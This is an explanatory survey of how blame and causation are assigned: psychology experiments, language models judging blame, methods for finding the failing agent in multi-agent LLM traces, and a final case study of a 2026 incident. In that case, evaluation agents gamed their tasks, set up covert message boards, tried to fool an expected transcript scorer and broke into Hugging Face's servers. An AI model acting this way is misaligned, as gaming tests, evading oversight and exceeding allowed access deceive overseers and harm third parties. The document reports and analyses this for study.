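Icard and colleagues explain these results by what people imagine when they judge a cause. They sometimes imagine that the action did not happen, and ask whether the outcome would have been avoided. At other times they imagine that it did happen, and ask whether it would still have been enough if other things had varied. People more readily imagine normal events than forbidden or unusual ones. If c is the chance that they imagine the action happening, then

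causal strength = (1 − c) × necessity + c × sufficiency.

Let a be the chance that they imagine the other agent's action. If both actions are needed, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is a, so the strength is 1 − c + ca. If either is enough, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength is c. Icard and colleagues therefore made the surprising prediction that breaking a rule should make an agent seem *less* of a cause when either action would have been enough.

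They confirmed it with 426 participants and four stories, one of them about deleting information from a network. The table shows how ratings out of 7 changed when an action was forbidden instead of allowed. The formula's values assume a chance of 0.9 for an allowed action and 0.1 for a forbidden one. The top row's ratings come from Icard and colleagues, and the bottom row's come from Kominsky and colleagues' motion detector case.

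| Who breaks the rule | Both needed: rating | Both needed: formula | Either enough: rating | Either enough: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent being judged | 3.37 → 5.61 | 0.91 → 0.99 | 4.18 → 3.25 | 0.90 → 0.10 |
| The other agent | 4.11 → 2.46 | 0.91 → 0.19 | 4.62 → 4.53 | 0.90 → 0.90 |

B and C are alternative causes in the deletion example. If people judge it the same way, they will call B less of a cause of the loss when B had no permission to send the command. If A broke a rule by granting access, A will seem more of a cause, and B and C will seem less of one.

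The formula correctly predicts the direction of each effect but not their relative sizes. For any values of c and a, it predicts that breaking the rule lowers the rule-breaker's score in the "either enough" case by at least as much as it raises it in the "both needed" case. In the experiment, breaking the rule lowered the rating by 0.93 in the "either enough" case and raised it by 2.24 in the "both needed" case.

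The reason may be that, as the psychologist Mark Alicke argues, people who want to blame somebody exaggerate that person's causal role. This would raise the rule-breaker's rating in both cases, adding to the rise in one and offsetting part of the fall in the other. Icard and colleagues found some sign of this, since breaking the rule made less difference in the one "both needed" story that ended well, a pattern Alicke had found before.

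The wish to blame cannot be the whole explanation, because it cannot explain why a rule-breaker would seem less of a cause. It also does not easily explain the ratings in another version of the e-mail story, in which the deleted messages contained viruses. Deleting them was a good result, so nobody needed to be excused for it, but Suzy's rating still fell from 4.27 to 2.90 when Billy broke the rule.

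### What the agents knew and how hard they tried

The order in which agents act affects blame, mainly because it affects what later agents know. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *When contributions make a difference*, asked 41 people about teams of three athletes who perform in turn. Each athlete can score up to 10 points, and the team needs 15 to qualify. If the first two athletes score 2 points each, the team cannot qualify, whatever the third one does. When all three scored the same, participants blamed the third about 2 points less than the others on a 10-point scale if failure was already certain, but about equally if it was not.

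The discount disappeared when the researchers told 78 other participants that the athletes didn't know one another's scores. In the timed variant of the deletion example, C isn't a cause under the definitions of actual causation, whatever it knew. But people may blame C more if it believed the data were still there when it sent its late command.

Athletes who scored badly also got more blame than those who scored well, even when they knew the result was already certain. Gerstenberg and Lagnado think this is reasonable because a good score shows that the athlete could have helped in a closer contest, and blame can encourage people to do better next time.

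Effort has a similar role in experiments where two people try to lift a box. Each person's force equals their strength multiplied by their effort. Suppose the box needs a force of 5, and each person supplies 2. One has a strength of 4 and makes 50 per cent effort, while the other has a strength of 10 and makes 20 per cent. They contribute equally to the failure, but the stronger one could have lifted the box by increasing effort to 30 per cent. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues report from their earlier work that people's judgements of blame and credit are best explained by combining how hard each person tried with how much harder they could have tried.

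People also consider agents' intentions and roles when judging responsibility. In three experiments on agents who help or hinder one another, the psychologist Sarah Wu and her colleagues found that the model that best fitted people's judgements combined what an agent caused with what it seemed to intend. In some of the stories, one agent influenced another only by signalling an intention.

*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) compares people who make a decision with people who carry it out. Earlier research found that people blame someone for a bad side effect of an action but do not praise them for a good one. This asymmetry appeared only for the deciders, which suggests that people judged the implementers less in moral terms. If the same holds for AI agents, a planner that orders a deletion will attract more moral criticism than the subagents that send the commands.

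That is still a guess, because these experiments provide little evidence about groups of people and machines. The triangle game teamed one person with three computer players, but Gerstenberg and Lagnado used it to compare models of responsibility and did not report whether participants judged the computer players differently from themselves.

### Language models as judges

Xiang and colleagues also gave the box-lifting problems to ten language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Most of the models assigned blame and credit mainly by how much force each person applied. In the example above, a judge who considers only force blames both people equally, but one who considers effort blames the stronger person more. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) found the same reliance on force when three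 OpenAI models allocated rewards.

All ten models' answers were close to people's when the lift succeeded and differed mainly when it failed. For failures, larger models came closer to people than smaller ones, but force usually still explained their answers best.

These results may not hold for current systems. The models tested ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and much more capable models have since replaced them all. The researchers also asked for a single number and averaged the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so the models had no chance to reason about what each person could have done. A model that works through the alternatives before answering might judge failures quite differently. An investigator who wants a language model's opinion on blame could easily check this with pairs of cases that differ only in effort.

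### Should a measure match these judgements?

Researchers disagree about what this evidence means for the formal definitions. *Following the FAD* argues that three theories of actual causation are meant to agree with what ordinary people say about particular cases, a requirement called the "folk attribution desideratum" (FAD). The three theories, which include Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition and Halpern and Hitchcock's version with normality, all failed in tests on several variations of a simple story. The paper argues that the two theories that use normality can be repaired if people's causal statements are a kind of judgement about responsibility.

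Halpern and Hitchcock do treat such judgements as evidence. *Graded Causation and Defaults* cites the experiments on norms in support of its normality ranking. The ranking can explain why a forbidden action seems more of a cause when both actions are needed, but not why it seems less of one when either is enough. In that case, B counts as a cause because of a world where neither agent acts, and forbidding B's action makes that world, if anything, more normal. B should therefore seem at least as much of a cause as when the action was allowed, but people rated B lower.

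The opposite view is that a theory need not fit these judgements. In *Folk Intuitions of Actual Causation*, Rose offers a "debunking" explanation, which traces people's intuitions to a source that gives no reason to trust them. He opens with the anthropologist Margaret Mead's observation that, among the Manus people of Papua New Guinea, an adult would usually mutter "a spirit" if a stone fell suddenly in the brush.

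Some experimental evidence supports this distrust. Icard and colleagues cite a study of abortion and euthanasia in which participants with opposite moral views also gave opposite answers about what the people involved had caused. A definition that reproduced such answers could not help two sides agree on the facts before they argued about fault. Lagnado and colleagues suspect that people are also good at building causal models that favour their own side in a dispute.

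Clark Glymour and others objected that definitions of actual causation rest on intuitions about a tiny fraction of the possible causal structures. Lagnado and colleagues accept this but think it matters less to psychology, because they are trying to predict judgements rather than define causation, and can work with general principles that vary between people and situations. They share the worry that judgements about simple games may not carry over to complicated ones.

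Criticality and the athletes' knowledge concern what each agent could expect before acting. There are good reasons to consider that when assigning blame, and Chockler and Halpern's separate degree of blame already does so in part. It is much harder to defend the idea that Suzy did less to delete the e-mails because Billy was not supposed to be logged on. An engineer who relied on that judgement might leave Suzy's side of the fault unrepaired, but a lawyer preparing for a jury trial would want to know that jurors may well think this way.

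## How is the failing agent found in systems of language-model agents?

An engineer repairing a system of AI agents usually starts from a trace, the record of the agents' steps. Reading a trace by hand is slow because there can be many steps. Magentic-One, a system used in many of the tests below, has five agents that do jobs such as planning, browsing the web and opening files, and one failed run can contain 130 steps. Automated failure attribution uses a program to identify the agent and the step at fault from the trace of a failed run.

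*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined this task and introduced a benchmark for it called Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failures by 127 systems trying to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One, by hand. Researchers usually report results for the two groups separately because traces from the algorithm-generated systems have at most 10 steps, while Magentic-One's are often much longer.

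### Two definitions of the failing step

Who&When asks for the *decisive error*. A mistake is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. If τ is the actual trace and τ(i,t) is the trace after correcting what agent i did at step t, the mistake is decisive when

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the failing step.

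Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, meaning that every feasible continuation of the run fails. A mistake does not yet make failure inevitable if a later agent has the job of catching it.

Suppose a user asks four agents to delete the logs from 2023, and they delete the logs from 2024 instead.

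| Step | What happens | Would correcting this step save the run? | Can the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner writes the wrong year in the plan | Yes | Yes, if the verifier notices |
| 2 | A worker writes a command that follows the plan | There is no mistake to correct | Yes, if the verifier notices |
| 3 | The verifier approves the command without comparing it with the request | Yes | No |
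| 4 | An executor runs the approved command | There is no mistake to correct | No |

Steps 1 and 3 both contain decisive errors. Who&When's rule selects the planner because it acted first. TraceElephant's rule selects the verifier because the run was recoverable until step 3.

Both answers point to useful repairs, since a better planner would make fewer mistakes and a better verifier would catch mistakes from any source. But TraceElephant's answer depends on who was supposed to check what. If no agent had the job of comparing the command with the request, failure would be inevitable from step 1, and both rules would pick the planner. "Feasible" also needs a limit, because language models sometimes do unexpected things. If a tiny chance of the executor noticing the wrong year counted as feasible, the failing step would move to step 4.

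A decisive error is a but-for cause, so if either of two mistakes would have been enough to cause the failure, neither is decisive. In the deletion example, if access had been open from the start, the trace would contain two harmful commands but no decisive error.

Zhang and colleagues' definition complicates this because it says that actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that includes correcting C's command, B's command becomes decisive just because it came first. If C acts as it did before, B's command is not decisive.

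When no single correction would prevent a failure, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. If B erased 600 records and C erased 400, this method selects B. If either command alone would have erased everything, correcting only one would not reduce the loss, so B and C are still tied.

### How certain are the labels?

Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading and labelling the Who&When traces. They were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled these by discussion. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the hand-crafted system's traces and considered 14 of the labels uncertain, some for more than one reason. In nine of these traces, the agents had tried several plans, each of which could fail at a different step. In seven, Ma and colleagues saw no clear error at the labelled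 step.

In five cases, the fault lay in how two agents worked together. For example, the orchestrator, which directs the other agents, told the web-browsing agent to click a control that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked an unrelated control instead of reporting the problem.

These doubts about the labels affect the scores. GPT-5 picked the labelled step in 53 per cent of the 15 traces with certain labels, but in 7 per cent of the 14 with uncertain labels.

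TraceElephant contains 220 failures from three systems. Chen and colleagues measured how well its annotators agreed before discussing their answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that allows for such disagreement by keeping several experts' answers and reasons for each failure.

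### Reading the log

The simplest approach is to ask a language model to read the log. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- *All at once*: the model reads the whole log, then names the agent and the step.
- *Step by step*: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- *Binary search*: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

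With GPT-4o, reading the whole trace at once found the failing agent most often (53.5 per cent of the time), and reading it step by step found the failing step most often (14.2 per cent). Random guessing would have found 19 per cent of the failing steps in the short, algorithm-generated traces, more than reading all at once did. A combined method, which chose the agent by reading all at once and then checked that agent's actions one by one, raised step accuracy on the hand-crafted system from 7.9 to 12.3 per cent.

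Although these verdicts were unreliable for individual failures, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error across the hand-crafted system's failures.

The low accuracy was partly due to the prompt. Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the hand-crafted system from 6 to 24 per cent by numbering the steps and adding a short reminder of the annotators' guidelines.

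Missing information also accounted for part of the difficulty. Who&When's logs record what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. TraceElephant's traces include both, along with a description of the system. A program that could search these full traces identified the failing agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the failing step in 30.3 per cent. With only the agents' outputs, it identified the agent in about 54 per cent of cases and the step in about 17 per cent. Letting the program rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33.3 per cent.

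Newer models do considerably better on Who&When. The table shows percentages that *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports for models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Model | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
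| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |

In 2025, GPT-4o found about 20 per cent of the failing steps in the algorithm-generated traces and 8 per cent in the other, longer traces when it read step by step. Opus 5 found 51 and 36 per cent. Small differences between models mean little here, because every score in the last two columns is a multiple of 1/28, which suggests a test set of 28 traces. If so, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 by a single trace.

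### Do models know more than they answer?

Zheng and colleagues also used probes to examine seven small open models. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained each probe on labelled traces to tell the failing step from the others, then used it to score every step in each new trace and picked the step with the highest score.

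For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best prompt found 14.3 per cent of the failing steps in the algorithm-generated traces, while the probe found 47.6 per cent, close to Opus 5's score. Probes beat the best prompt for all seven models and in both groups of traces.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the failing step that does not appear in their answers. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled failures and the prompted models were not. Some of the probes' success may come from patterns in the labels, such as where in a trace errors tend to occur.

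A second experiment further supports the conclusion. Attention heads are components that determine which parts of the text a model draws on. Zheng and colleagues used the labelled traces to find the heads that most reliably pointed to the failing step, then fed their signal into the heads that most influenced the answer. This raised the accuracy of the Qwen model's own answers to 30.2 per cent. The technique requires access to a model's internals, so an outside investigator could not use it on a closed model such as Opus 5.

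### Following a mistake through the trace

Other methods do more than ask for a verdict, and most of them need more than the text of the failed run.

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Reading the log | The text of the failed run |
| Building a dependency graph | The text, with enough detail to show which steps used which information |
| Correcting a step and rerunning | A saved state for each step and a way to resume from it |
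| Comparing many runs | A way to repeat the whole task, and some runs that succeed |
| Training a tracer | Many failed runs with labels for training, then only the text of the new failure |
| Sharing credit by Shapley value | Usually a way to rerun the task with chosen steps or agents changed, and a score for each result |

A log lists steps in order but does not show how a mistake spread from one to another. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use a language model to reconstruct this in five stages:

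1. Find the step where the failure became visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. Link each step to the earlier steps whose information it used.
3. Follow the links backwards from the visible failure to collect the relevant steps.
4. Go through those steps in order and mark where an error entered, spread, changed or was put right. Separately, look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress.
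5. Choose up to two suspects from the chains of errors and two from the loops, then judge which correction would have prevented the failure.

In the four-step trace, the links lead back from the executor to the planner, where the wrong year first appears. On Who&When, the method's step accuracy was higher than the best earlier result by 4.40 percentage points for the algorithm-generated traces and 3.45 for the others.

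Wang and colleagues also build a graph, but add a link only if the earlier step seems both necessary and sufficient for the later one. They report gains in step accuracy of up to 8.27 per cent. The necessity condition could miss duplicate causes. If two agents give A the same false assurance and A would have acted on either one alone, neither assurance was necessary, so the graph would not link either one to A's action.

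### Correcting a step and rerunning

Both graph methods ask a language model to imagine what a correction would have changed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that researchers should actually make the correction and run the agents again, because a reader of a finished transcript cannot distinguish what caused the failure from what merely occurred alongside it.

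Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, does this in four stages:

1. Split the trace into trials, one for each plan the agents tried.
2. Ask a language model to suggest a faulty step in each trial.
3. Rewrite the orchestrator's plan or instructions at that step.
4. Restore the state saved just before the step and run the agents from there three times.

DoVer counts a suspicion as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts a suspicion as refuted if the agents follow the new instruction in at least two runs but still get little or no further. In one case, the web-browsing agent was suspected of failing to find a data file. DoVer told it to open the file, which it had already done, and the task failed again.

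The corrected runs succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time on questions from Who&When, 27.5 per cent on an easier set of research questions, and 49 per cent on maths problems with a different group of agents. Ma and colleagues also tried two methods in which a model critiques the final answer and then tries to improve it. Neither fixed any of 26 failures on which DoVer had some success.

Many of DoVer's tests were inconclusive, including 57 of the 99 trials in one set. Some agents could not carry out the new instruction. The browsing agent, for example, could not jump to the bottom of a page. After the researchers gave it that ability and improved its handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three of the previously inconclusive cases.

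A successful rerun shows that an edit was enough to save the run, but not that the edited step contained the mistake. The new instruction may have steered the agents around the mistake, and Ma and colleagues found failures that any of several edits could repair. An engineer can adopt any edit that works, but an investigator who must decide which company's agent was at fault needs further evidence.

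Reruns also depend on restoring the saved state accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states from an environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model added randomness. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

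The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed every difference. The final result of the task never changed in these tests, so nobody knows how often such errors would mislead an investigator. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the rerun methods they examined reports how closely its reruns match the original.

### Comparing many runs

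Programmers often look for a bug by running many tests and suspecting the code that failing tests use most. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, apply this idea to agents. Their method, FAMAS, repeats the failed task several times from the start. A language model turns each log into a list of who did what and what resulted, and groups together different descriptions of the same action. FAMAS then scores each action in the original trace by how closely it goes with failure. A standard score of this kind, called Ochiai, is

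suspicion = f / √(F × (f + s)),

where F is the number of failed runs, f is how many of them include the action, and s is how many successful runs include it.

Suppose three runs fail and two succeed. A badly worded web search that occurs in all three failed runs and neither successful one scores 3/√(3 × 3) = 1. Opening the browser, which happens in all five runs, scores 3/√(3 × 5) = 0.77. FAMAS adjusts these scores for how active each agent is, so that it does not overlook agents that rarely act. It found 29.35 per cent of the failing steps in Who&When, about 50 per cent more than the best earlier method.

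This approach can find duplicate causes that leave no decisive error. If B and C both send delete commands in every failed run and neither does in any successful one, both commands score 1. But the score measures only association, so a wrong answer that always follows the bad search scores as high as the search. If every run fails, every action that the agents always repeat also scores as high.

### Training a tracer

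In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find failing steps, using more than 2,000 labelled failures that they created in two ways. For a run that failed, a language model given the right answer proposes a small correction to the first step and reruns everything after it. It repeats this with each later step until the run succeeds, and the step it corrected last becomes the label. For a run that succeeded, a program inserts an error into one step, and if the run then fails, that step becomes the label.

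The trained model beat Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on Who&When by up to 18.18 per cent. Giving its diagnoses to existing multi-agent systems improved their performance by 4.8 to 14.2 per cent.

Labels from reruns may place mistakes too early, because agents can behave differently each time. Suppose the real mistake is at step 3, and the agent avoids it by luck in 20 per cent of reruns. Changing something harmless at step 1 or step 2 also reruns step 3, so the run succeeds after each change 20 per cent of the time. A search that tests steps in order and stops at the first success would therefore stop before reaching step 3 in 1 − 0.8² = 36 per cent of such cases.

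Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out this problem with reruns and proposes a different rule. The method has the agents decide again from each step many times, without correcting anything, and measures how often the outcome changes. The cause is the *latest* step at which deciding again still makes a statistically clear difference. In the example this is step 3, because rerunning from step 4 never helps. In the four-step trace it is the verifier's step, if the verifier sometimes notices the wrong year, so Shah's rule agrees with TraceElephant's.

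Later tracers are smaller and faster. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) converts each step into a list of numbers and scores the whole sequence with a small neural network. It improved step accuracy on Who&When by 4.76 per cent for the algorithm-generated traces and 10.35 per cent for the others. It took 0.61 seconds per algorithm-generated trace, compared with 2.92 seconds for the fastest method that uses a language model as judge.

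*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) adds information about which agent took each step and how the agents interact. In the paper's tests on the dataset created for AgenTracer, its model found 63.3 per cent of the failing steps, compared with 52.7 per cent for StepFinder, 32.7 per cent for the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 22.4 per cent for AgenTracer.

### Sharing credit by Shapley value

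An investigator can divide responsibility for a failure among several steps instead of choosing one. Shah treats the steps as players and calculates their Shapley values. A coalition is a set of steps kept as they happened, while the agents decide all the other steps again. The coalition's value is the probability that the run then fails.

Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when an agent redoes it. If both steps are redone, the probability of failure is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If one step is held at its original error and the other is redone, the probability is 0.3, and if both are held it is 1. Holding a step therefore adds 0.21 if it is held first and 0.7 if it is held second, and the step's share is the average, 0.455. The two shares add up to 0.91, which leaves out the 0.09 chance that the run would have failed even with both steps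 redone.

In a simulated case with this total, Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps, and about zero for a third step that made no difference. Measuring one step at a time would overcount, because deciding again from the first step also reruns the second. Deciding again from the first step lowers the probability of failure by 0.91, and deciding again from the second lowers it by 0.7, which add up to 1.61.

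Shah has validated the method only on simulated cases with known answers, and it does not yet cover tools with real side effects. Estimating the shares takes hundreds of runs, and an investigator can't delete a real database in each one. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) instead combines Shapley values with a causal graph inferred from existing logs, so its results depend on whether the graph is right.

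Other researchers divide credit among agents. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), an agent that lowers the system's performance can receive a negative share. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley credit to train agents and reports average improvements of 23.66 per cent over single-agent methods and 14.05 per cent over other multi-agent methods. The training also rewarded correct final answers and good use of tools, so the Shapley credit does not account for the whole improvement.

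The characteristic function is as hard to choose here as in a legal case. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that a system's performance depends on how its agents are connected as well as on which agents are present. Removing a planner might stop all work, while replacing it with a simpler one might change little, so the two choices would give the planner very different shares. The fault may also lie outside the agents. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which studies losses by financial agents, uses the Shapley value only to divide the effect of infrastructure faults among individual messages.

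### Why scores on different benchmarks do not compare

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained and tested one method on several benchmarks. The method found 90.86 per cent of the failing steps in Who&When Pro but only 27.06 per cent in TraceElephant. The failures in TraceElephant arose naturally, whereas those in Who&When Pro were created by inserting one error into each run. The method compares words and short strings of letters, so it may have done better on Who&When Pro because the inserted errors contain distinctive wording.

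Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller and older model than Opus 5, found 62 per cent of the failing steps in Who&When Pro without special training, while Opus 5 found 36 per cent in the traces of Who&When's hand-crafted system. These figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't show that Qwen is better at finding mistakes.

Scores also depend on whether the program is given the correct answer to the task. TraceElephant's 65.9 and 30.3 per cent were measured with the answer provided, and they fall to 59.1 and 26.1 per cent without it. An investigator often won't have the correct answer. Scores depend on definitions too, since a program that always found the earliest decisive error would name the planner in the four-step trace and be marked wrong on TraceElephant.

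Even two results on Who&When may not be comparable, because researchers use different subsets of its traces and different prompts. A fair comparison must give each method the same traces, labels and information. An operator choosing a method would learn most by testing the candidates on natural failures of its own system.

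## Do these methods work when a failure emerges from interaction?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to do it. Hundreds of agents with separate tasks influenced one another over several days, and no single trace contains the whole failure. In the benchmarks for failure attribution, by contrast, a few agents share one task, and an expert can usually label the step that went wrong.

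OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages to reconstruct what happened. Many agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. While looking for ways to cheat, some discovered that they could leave notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the store to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

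Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. Submitting those flags would have earned full marks, but the agents had read ExploitGym's paper and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without solving the task. OpenAI had set up no such check, but the agents kept looking for ways to fool it, and that search led to the break-in. On 11 July, one agent got Hugging Face's servers to release private data, and another posted the method on the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours by then, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

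Wijk and colleagues used AI models to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The models classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Most had more than one motive. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail.

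### How much did each of 700 agents matter?

Suppose, for illustration, that all 700 agents contributed equally and that any m of them would have been enough to cause the harm. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each agent a degree of responsibility of 1/(701 − m), while the Shapley value gives each a share of 1/700.

| Agents needed (m) | Degree of responsibility of each | Shapley share of each |
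|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/700 | 1/700 |
| 350 | 1/351 | 1/700 |
| 690 | 1/11 | 1/700 |
| 700 | 1 | 1/700 |

Each agent does the same thing in every row, but its degree of responsibility ranges from almost nothing to the maximum. The Shapley share stays the same only because the model treats the agents as interchangeable and the shares must add up to one, so it doesn't show how many agents the break-in needed.

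Nobody knows m. One agent found the first way in, and another was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, which suggests that a few agents might have been enough. But Wijk and colleagues think the group did several things on the board that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. They add that it is hard to be sure without more experiments.

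An investigator may not need to know exactly how many agents the break-in required. An agent's degree of responsibility exceeds 1/10 only if the break-in needed at least 692 of the 700 agents, which seems unlikely. Each agent's degree is therefore probably small, but mainly because so many others joined in. Responsibility was diluted in the same way when B's operator ran a second copy of B.

The number of agents to count also depends on which outcome the investigator wants to explain. When Hugging Face's servers first released data, only about a fifth of the agents then active on the board were taking part in the attack. Agents that joined later that day cannot have caused that first release. The full extent of the damage is a different outcome. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An investigator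 could list which agent took each repository without estimating a threshold.

The closest thing to an experiment was an accident early on 12 July, when a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. By then, all eleven agents that they ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, although agents still reached its private source code on 13 July. We cannot infer m from this drop, because coordinators and followers stopped together after the group had already gained much of its access. The remaining agents also had less reason to continue, because the group had found little about the scorer.

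The coordinators' role raises the problem of the obedient gang. Under the 2015 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, a follower who shoots because his leader does is not a cause of the harm. One of the main coordinators attacked Hugging Face and assigned parts of the attack to others. But most of the 100 agents joined without an assignment, so few could be ruled out as causes on the grounds that they followed a particular leader. Many were reacting to the group as a whole. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If that agent had stayed out, hundreds of others would still have encouraged the next one to join.

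### What counts as one agent?

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. An investigator could count each run as an agent, which gives 700, or each model, which gives two.

Counting models makes the result much less sensitive to the threshold. Suppose 665 of the 700 agents ran the internal model, 35 ran Sol, and every agent counted equally.

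| Agents needed (m) | Internal model's degree | Sol's degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 35 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 36 to 665 | 1 | 0 |
| 666 to 700 | 1 | 1 |

The internal model is a but-for cause if the break-in needed more than 35 agents. It may be a but-for cause even if 35 or fewer would have been enough, because the calculation assumes that the Sol agents would have acted the same way without the others. According to OpenAI, agents running the internal model created the message board used in July and discovered the main route into Hugging Face. Without those agents, the 35 Sol agents might never have found one another.

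Counting by model helps an engineer decide what to retrain or withdraw, but it doesn't show what each agent knew or chose, because copies of a model can behave differently. One agent concluded that the attack was malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and a third vetoed the plan as social engineering. Measures of blame that depend on beliefs have to treat each run separately, because each agent had read different messages and had a different amount of its budget left.

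Even a single run can be hard to define. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent then directed hundreds of others. If it was continuing the first agent's plan, an investigator might reasonably treat the two as one. Conversely, one run could be treated as two when technical faults reset an agent to an earlier state. One such agent found messages on the board that it did not remember sending.

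When the question is who pays, OpenAI operated every run, so there is nothing to divide among the agents.

### Should the board, the test and the developer be variables?

A model that includes only the agents cannot show that anything else was a cause. The two investigations suggest several other possible causes, some with stronger evidence than others.

Whether the agents had any way to leave messages for one another is a better variable than whether the main message board existed. Removing that board would probably have changed little. OpenAI had erased an earlier board on 6 July, when it replaced the software store, and agents were communicating again within two days. The main board's founder started it about five hours after another board had appeared, without knowing about the other one.

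The impossible tasks are a stronger candidate. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part, so the unsolved tasks may have mattered partly because they kept agents working for longer.

The agents' false belief about the scorer may have given them motives both to study the scorer and to look for someone else's solution. An agent that expected its flag to count would have had no reason to do the first and little reason to do the second. Correcting the belief might therefore have removed both motives, while removing only one might have changed nothing. This is an untested inference from the agents' reasoning. Telling agents that nothing would check their transcripts would also have made the test easy to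 cheat.

OpenAI's own decisions belong in the model too. On 27 June, a security alert led its staff to agents that were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had already gained administrator control of the store on 26 June, but OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July, after the store had stopped working. The company made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. If it had ended the tests instead, the break-in would not have happened. The decision to resume therefore passes the but-for test and has a degree of responsibility of 1, whatever m is.

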